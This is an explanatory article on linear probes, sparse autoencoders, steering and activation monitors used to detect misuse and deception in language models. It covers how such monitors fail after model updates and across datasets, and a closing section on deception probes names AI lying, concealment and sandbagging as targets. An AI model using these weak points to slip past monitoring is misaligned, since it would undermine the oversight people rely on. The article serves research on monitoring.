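# Why linear probes and sparse features are tied to one language model, and how far they transfer

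## What are linear probes, sparse features and activation monitors?

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for working out what the numbers inside a language model represent. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes a text, and some of what they encode can be described plainly, such as that the text is in French, that a statement is false or that a request is harmful. A linear probe tests for one such property by taking a weighted sum of the numbers. A sparse autoencoder splits the same numbers into a large set of candidate properties that nobody named in advance. Both are useful in practice because they can flag a problem with little compute before the model's answer is sent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research contributed to probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch misuse.

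Researchers fit linear probes and sparse features to the activations of one particular model. The model's owner then fine-tunes it, compresses it to save money, and eventually replaces it. It is still unclear how well the probes and features work after these changes, which matters to anyone who relies on a monitor built from them.

### Activations and the residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary, and this vector, the embedding, is where the computation starts. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "bank" can come to depend on a "river" earlier in the sentence.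 It also has a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

h after layer ℓ = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

A token's vector h at a given layer is called its activation (or hidden state). It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

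A 100-token prompt in a 40-layer model thus has 4,000 activations, and anyone building a probe has to choose which to use. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model and average their linear probe's scores over all tokens. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses only the final token of the prompt and builds a separate probe at each of six depths.

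### Reading and writing along a direction

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. With h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, 1.5) and b = 1, the score is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5. Real probes do the same sum over thousands of coordinates. The weights w are also a direction in the space of activations: the score rises as h moves along w and stays put as h moves at right angles to it.

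Researchers usually find w and b by logistic regression. They collect labeled prompts, say 500 harmful and 500 harmless ones, run them through the model, and save the activation for each. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s) turns a score s into a number between 0 and 1, and the fitting procedure adjusts w and b until those numbers match the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the language model. Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat this method as the baseline that more elaborate methods must outperform in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI.

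A simpler method needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation over examples without the concept from the average over examples with it, and uses the result as the direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false statements. Using this direction as a yes-or-no classifier also requires a boundary, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) puts halfway between the two averages.

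Logistic regression and the mean difference can give different directions on the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical case in which the statements also vary in a property unrelated to truth, and the direction for that property is not at right angles to the truth direction. The mean difference still points along truth because the other property averages out. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to keep the other property from affecting the score. In their experiments, the mean difference classified about as well as logistic regression, and intervening along it had more effect on the model's outputs.

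This rests on a distinction that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes explicit, between the vector that a feature adds to the activation and the vector that best recovers the feature from the activation. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then has the activation (2, 1). Its dot product with cat's own vector, (1, 0), is 2, which is too high because "happy" contributes 1 of it. Its dot product with (1, −1) is 1, the correct value.

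A direction can also be used to steer a model, by replacing the activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) takes the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions and adds it to the activations on harmless ones. On a Llama 3 model, steering at layer nine produced refusals in 94% of cases. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, the refusal rate was well below that achieved with a direction computed for refusal itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which are mean differences for character traits. Steering with a negative α suppresses the trait, and the same vector can be used to predict, from the last token of the prompt, how strongly the trait will show in the reply.

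### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines both more loosely, with "all or the vast majority" of features being linear in the strong form and some being approximately linear in the weak form.

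The strong form is probably false, since several groups have found features with another shape, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, but almost nothing could refute it, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature that was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose replacing the general claim with a test of whether a linear readout gets the error below a stated tolerance for one model, one location inside it, one precisely defined feature and one set of test inputs.

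Each of the four items in this definition matters. In a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. The model is the item that matters most to anyone who hopes to reuse a probe, because under this definition a direction found in one network is not guaranteed to work in another.

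Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features an activation can hold can grow exponentially with its number of coordinates, provided that only a few features are present in any one text and a linear probe need only recover each feature to within a fixed error. Storing more features than coordinates in one vector is called superposition. Researchers built the next tool because superposition makes single coordinates hard to interpret.

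### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires a concept and labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires neither. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version. An encoder turns the activation h, with its d coordinates, into n unit values z, where n is usually much larger than d. A decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

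z = ReLU(E(h − c) + e)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, c is a learned centre, e is a learned offset for each unit, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the following loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sum of the unit values multiplied by λ, so every active unit adds to the loss. Without a penalty of this kind, training would not push the units to be selective.

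The penalty also shrinks the values of units that should be strongly active. Gao and colleagues replace it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and they train on the reconstruction error alone. Suppose there are six units, k is 2, and the encoder produces (0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.7, 0.9, 0). TopK leaves (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7, 0, 0), and the rebuilt activation is c plus 3.1 times the second column of D plus 1.7 times the fourth. Real dictionaries are far bigger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million units on GPT-4. Tillman and Mossing used about 512,000 units on GPT-4o with k = 64, so roughly one unit in 8,000 is active on any token.

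An SAE feature is one of these units. Its row of E is the direction it detects, and its column of D is the direction it writes into the reconstruction. The detecting half is a weighted sum with a cutoff, which makes it a linear probe trained without labels. (Under TopK the cutoff depends on how active the other units are, so Tillman and Mossing switch to a fixed threshold when they use the features for monitoring.) People name a feature after training by looking at the texts that activate it. The best-known example, which Lee and colleagues recount, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning it up steered the model's output toward the bridge. A second training run on the same activations can yield a different dictionary.

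### From a score to an alarm

An activation monitor is a probe or a feature with a threshold τ. If the score exceeds τ, the system blocks the answer or passes the conversation to a slower, more careful check. The monitor needs very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that such monitors use about a million times less compute than monitors that are themselves language models.

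Take ten invented prompts and their scores:

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five harmful | 3.1, 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.4 |
| Five harmless | 0.9, −0.2, −0.8, −1.5, −2.3 |

With the threshold at 0, the monitor flags four of the five harmful prompts (a true-positive rate of 80%) and one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). These two rates are its operating point. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses one more harmful prompt.

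AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. Here, five harmful and five harmless prompts make 25 pairs. The top three harmful prompts score above all five harmless ones, the fourth scores above four, and the last scores above three. That is 22 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

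If a change to the model shifted all activations by the same vector u, every score would move by w·u, so a shift with w·u = 1 would add 1 to every score.

| Case | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.88 |
| Threshold 1 | 60% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Threshold 0, all scores raised by 1 | 100% | 60% | 0.88 |

The false alarms have tripled but the ranking is unchanged, so someone who checked only the AUROC after the change would conclude that the monitor was fine.

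A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false positives rare. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, which learns which tokens to weight, had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A limit of 1% is reasonable because even at that rate, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would get 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe should not act alone where false alarms directly affect users, and that it works better as a first filter.

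### New inputs, updates and different models

The monitor compares w·φ(x) + b with the threshold τ, where φ(x) is the activation that a model produces for text x at the chosen layer and token. The conditions in which the monitor is used can change in three ways, and each requires separate evidence that the monitor still works.

When a probe is applied to new kinds of input, the texts change but the model, and therefore φ, stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to very long ones. McKenzie and colleagues got better results when they trained probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on realistic conversations. Their main result uses activations from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, so it doesn't show how updating the model would affect the probe.

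A model update replaces φ with a new function φ′, so the same text yields a somewhat different activation. Duan defines an update as a change to the weights or numerical precision that keeps the architecture and tokenizer interface. Fine-tuning on new examples and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, both count as updates. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), operators often train a monitor once and keep it fixed through such updates. A frozen probe still runs and returns a score because the activation vectors have the same number of entries as before.

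A different model is a network from another training run, often of another size. If w has 2,000 weights and the new activations have 4,000 coordinates, the sum w·h is undefined. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit an alignment map, a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same text, and use it to transfer the direction. If the two models have the same width, the old probe will run on the new one without a map or an error message, but the scores can be meaningless.

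## Does the model use what a probe reads?

When a linear probe classifies well, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is enough to predict whether a concept is present. The model's later layers may still not use that sum. Each layer reads only part of the residual stream, which can contain a lot of information that is just a by-product of other computations. For example, a probe might detect from the activations that an arithmetic question is in capitals, even though the capitals don't affect the model's answer.

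A probe that reads by-products the model doesn't use can be acceptable as a monitor, which only has to sort texts correctly. It is not enough for anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by pushing along the probe's direction, or who takes a high score as evidence that the model acts on the concept. Such a probe may also stop working sooner, because it depends on correlations that the model's own task may not preserve. An update could break the probe while leaving the behaviour much as it was.

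The two standard checks are control tasks, which test whether the probe found the information in the activations or learned the task by itself, and causal interventions, which test whether changing the activations changes the model's output.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy then reflects the probe's ability to learn and is weak evidence about the model. They therefore train the same probe on a control task, which it can only learn by memorising, and measure how well it does.

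In part-of-speech tagging, each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags (noun, verb and so on). For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. There is no grammar behind these tags, and a probe can get them right only by recovering which word the activation came from and memorising that word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

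| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict real grammar equally well, but the large neural network learns nonsense tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

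Control tasks rest on the false assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. Each word's random tag is a function of the word's identity, which activations do encode. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control task with a count of the bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that succeeds only through a complicated fit.

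The random labels should also preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into the model will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the control by 0.284 AUROC on average in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. For a harmfulness probe, one could shuffle labels among prompts on the same topic.

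The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But the model may encode a property without using it.

### Causal interventions

Researchers test whether later layers depend on a concept by changing the activation while the model runs and observing the output. They can add a direction (steering), remove the activation's component along it (ablation), or replace part of the activation with the corresponding part of the model's activation on another text (an interchange intervention). If they swap in the "plural" part from another sentence and the model then produces a plural verb, later computation depends on that part.

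A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether the model relies on a concept, because other directions may still encode it. A probe refitted after the ablation could detect the concept in those directions.

The probe's weight vector w can be a poor direction for changing a concept, even though it detects the concept best.

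### Why the best probe is not the mean difference

Suppose activations have just two coordinates. The average activation with the concept minus the average without it is Δμ = (1, 0), so only the first coordinate differs between the classes. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If each class follows a bell curve, the AUROC of a direction w depends on how far apart the two average scores are, measured in standard deviations of the score within a class:

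d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With the mean difference as the probe, w = (1, 0), the gap is 1, the standard deviation is 1 and the AUROC is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. With w = (1, −0.9), the gap is still 1, because the second coordinate adds nothing. The variance of the score falls to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the standard deviation is 0.44, d′ is 2.29 and the AUROC is about 0.95.

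The second coordinate is useless for classifying by itself, but it tracks the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first cancels most of that noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same effect in brain recording. A classifier can put a large weight on a channel that picks up only the heartbeat, because subtracting that channel removes noise from another. A surgeon who used large weights to locate the source of the signal could operate in the wrong place.

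The general result takes a few lines. The best linear probe maximises d′. Rescaling w leaves d′ unchanged, and setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ Δμ, so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

This is the Fisher discriminant. In the example it gives (1, −0.9), up to scale. Haufe and colleagues also prove how to get from a probe back to the way its signal shows up in the data, by multiplying w by the covariance of all the activations, Σₕ. If a share π of the examples has the concept, then Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and for w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

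Σₕw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the result points along the mean difference. If the classes are equally common, Σₕ in the example has variances 1.25 and 1 and covariance 0.9, and multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0). Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and Σₕw a pattern. Garg and colleagues draw much the same distinction between the vector that recovers a feature and the vector that the feature adds. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but otherwise their directions usually differ.

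This affects steering. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate. A push of length 1 along the mean difference moves that coordinate by 1, while a push of the same length along the best probe moves it by only 0.74, because part of the push lowers the second coordinate instead.

The best probe is also more sensitive to model updates than the mean difference. If an update removed the correlation but kept the class means and variances the same, the frozen probe (1, −0.9) would drop from 0.95 to 0.70, while the mean difference would stay at 0.76.

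None of this proves that the model uses the mean difference. That direction includes whatever differs on average between the two sets of texts, which could be their length or style as well. We need an experiment to find out which direction affects the model's behavior.

### Probing and steering in three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this experiment on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Earlier work had compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a range of directions between the two:

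w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much the covariance counts. The unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, τ is 1, and the direction goes from (1, −0.9) at λ = 0 to (1, −0.45) at λ = τ and (1, −0.08) at λ = 10τ, approaching the mean difference as λ grows. In a real model, λ must be greater than zero because Σ has no inverse when there are thousands of coordinates and fewer examples than coordinates.

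They studied sentiment with Yelp reviews and truthfulness with answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the model's probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of a positive word over a negative one after "Overall, the experience was".

A direction could look effective merely because it disturbs the model more than the others do. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

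Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest between λ = 10τ and 316τ, which is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction clearly beat the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference.

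The sentiment result turned out to depend on the texts. The probe had read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the steering prompt had an extra instruction. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for both jobs, the results for the direction at λ = τ changed as follows:

| Concept and model | Steering effect relative to the mean difference, original texts | With matched texts |
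|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness, and the advantage of the in-between directions disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks to 31% in Qwen. The value for truthfulness in Gemma is an outlier because the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction, which makes everything else look strong by comparison.

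The locations of the two peaks are more stable than these ratios. In all six matched comparisons, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model, the same was true in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all.

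The geometry explains much of this. Directions at the probe end have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and can be applied only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as it can before reaching the limit on side effects. If only the part of a push along the mean difference contributes to steering, these directions should steer weakly. Predictions based on that assumption match the shape of the steering curves well (correlations of 0.91 to 1.00). Gemma is the most extreme case of the split between what a probe reads and what the model uses. Its mean difference for truthfulness has an AUROC of 0.60, barely above chance, yet pushing along it still changes the model's preferences between answers.

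Steering with a probe's direction instead of the mean difference loses more for some concepts than for others. For a third concept, "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker pushed the models toward replying "I don't know" to questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The mean difference raised abstention by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1. So an intervention needs a control too, since almost any push can change answers that the model was unsure of.

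This evidence covers three concepts in three mid-sized models, and a change in the preference between two answers may not change which one the model gives. It is still good evidence that a high AUROC does not predict how well a direction steers. The two uses also differ in how well they transfer between models, with probes keeping more of their performance than mean differences did in most of the pairs tested.

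### The same features in different algorithms

Knowing that a model uses a feature doesn't tell us what the model computes with it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) show this in *The Clock and the Pizza* with small networks trained to add whole numbers modulo 59, where the count starts again at 0 after 58.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with a variant whose attention was constant. Both learned to place the numbers around circles. On a given circle, the number a has coordinates (cos ωa, sin ωa), where ω sets the spacing. A linear probe for these coordinates would succeed on the embeddings of either network.

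The standard network adds the angles, which is called the "clock" method. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network with constant attention averages the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This is called the "pizza" method because the lines cut the disc into slices. For 10 and 3, the line runs at 15°, and doubling this gives 30° again.

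The two methods give a candidate answer c different scores:

clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the distance is 0. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the pizza method can't tell the two pairs apart on a single circle, although their sums differ. The network distinguishes such pairs by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle and 91.4% when they left it with three.

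They confirmed the difference by testing the networks' output scores and gradients, which a probe does not read. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The gradients of the scores with respect to the two inputs were nearly identical in that network (a similarity of 99.37%), as the pizza method requires. In the standard network, the similarity was 33.36%.

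Whether these count as two algorithms depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders together determine a number. Groups of neurons respond to numbers at nearly regular spacings, and the groups jointly pick out the answer. The networks still differ at a lower level. Changing the distance between a and b changes the score of the correct answer in one network but hardly affects it in the other.

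### How much a causal test can settle

One reply is that probes were never meant to identify algorithms, and that causal tests can. These tests use the framework of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops as a theoretical foundation for explaining networks. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for the parts of the network's activations that correspond to each variable. An interchange intervention then replaces one of these parts with its value from another input. If the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts, the test succeeds. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of tests that succeed.

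The variables rarely correspond to single coordinates of the activation, so the researcher first fits an invertible map that rearranges the activation, makes the swap in the new coordinates, and maps the result back. Most work uses only linear maps. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and some concepts seem to be encoded nonlinearly, so a more flexible map looks like an improvement.

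Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm, which makes the causal test uninformative. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activation and arrange the swap so that the network produces the desired output. As with the probes that Hewitt and Liang studied, the map itself can perform the computation that the researcher credits to the model.

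This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models, with random weights, against an algorithm that completes sentences such as "Ana and Ben sat down, and Ben gave the book to" with the right name. With nonlinear maps, these models reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for that algorithm. The smallest trained models also passed, although they cannot complete such sentences correctly.

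Keeping the map linear prevents this, but it assumes in advance how the model encodes its variables. If a linear test fails, the model may not use the variable, or it may encode the variable in some other way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow. They found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler during training, so running the same test on an untrained copy of the model gives a useful baseline.

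Steering along a mean difference avoids the worst of this problem because it adds one fixed vector and doesn't fit a map to make the test succeed. But it supports only the narrower claim that adding the vector changes the model's output. Without the added vector, the model may produce the same output through a different mechanism.

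## Can one direction stand for a whole concept?

A direction gives each text one number. This works for a concept that is either present or absent, or that comes in degrees. It works badly for the day of the week, because the days run in a loop, with Sunday next to Monday.

### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the months. To their knowledge, nobody had shown before that a language model's answers depend on such a circle. If Monday is at 0° and the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their coordinates are as follows:

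| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives the same score to Tuesday and Sunday, to Wednesday and Saturday, and to Thursday and Friday. The second coordinate separates all three pairs. Rotating the probe's axis helps a little, since most angles give the seven days seven different scores. But even at the best angle, the closest two scores are only 0.19 apart, while neighbouring days in the plane are 0.87 apart. The scores also don't follow the order of the week, since Sunday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

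One direction is still enough to detect a single day. The direction that points at Wednesday gives Wednesday a score of 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, and the other days less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. But a linear probe that reads only this plane can't detect a set of days that aren't neighbours, such as "Tuesday or Friday", because no straight line separates those two days from the other five.

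Two coordinates may describe two separate features that happen to occur together, such as a city's latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active on the same text. The circle of days is not reducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing the first narrows the second to at most two values, and they are often active together, because most days need both.

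To check whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation to the circle, moved the point on the circle to a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about that day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

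A model that reads the day or month from a circle may still do arithmetic without using that circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for other sums, and then converts 14 to February.

If the days lie on a circle, a point between Monday and Tuesday might also mean something, perhaps late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late" moved the representation of a day toward the next day and "very early" moved it toward the previous one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, concluded from tests on Llama 3.1 8B that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Naming the hour moved a day's representation by at most 6.3°, although neighbouring days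 are 44° to 60° apart, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shift the points for all seven days together. The typical scatter within one day was 0.65 of the circle's radius, close to the distance between neighbouring days. Subtracting the shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius. The days keep their arrangement relative to one another, but a probe with fixed boundaries in this plane would often misclassify them.

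### Deception probes and the prompts behind them

We know in advance that there are seven weekdays and what order they come in, but we have no such list for deception. Deception includes lying under pressure, leaving out an awkward fact, and deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

A common way to build a deception probe is to present a factual statement as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The reply is worded the same both times, so the probe must learn to tell from the activations which instruction preceded it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer.

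The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares partly reflect how widely each factor varied, since there were dozens of instruction pairs but only three layers of Gemma. Still, two people looking for "the deception direction" with different instructions could get probes of very different quality.

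Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

A universal probe gained 0.032 over the standard one, and matching the probe to the dataset gained 0.108. The second gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each winner on the same data they used to score it. When they picked the winner on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of these datasets but was among the best three on only 8. So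 specialised probes help, but their labels are an unreliable guide to which one to use.

There are probably far fewer than 16 distinct directions. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so one of these probes could largely replace the other five. All 16 probes fell into four groups.

### Rival accounts of the geometry

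Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested four accounts of what a deception probe detects, using Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters:

- a single direction
- a subspace, in which different kinds of deception use different directions
- a cone, in which a direction signals deception but its opposite has no such meaning
- entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens

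There is strong evidence against entropy as an explanation for the probe's performance. Entropy's correlation with the probe's score stayed between -0.454 and 0.454, and removing entropy's contribution from the activations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The tests for a cone were inconclusive.

Kumar trained deception probes on the leading principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with one component, depending on the model, and between 0.91 and 0.99 with five. These results show only that the direction of greatest variance is a poor deception probe, although Kumar takes them as decisive evidence against a single direction. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same dataset, where a small neural network did no better.

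Transfer between datasets is a better test. If deception had one direction, a probe trained on one dataset should work on the others. Kumar used factual questions with an instruction to answer falsely, role-play that called for deception, and replies that contradicted the model's own beliefs. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model:

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
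|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

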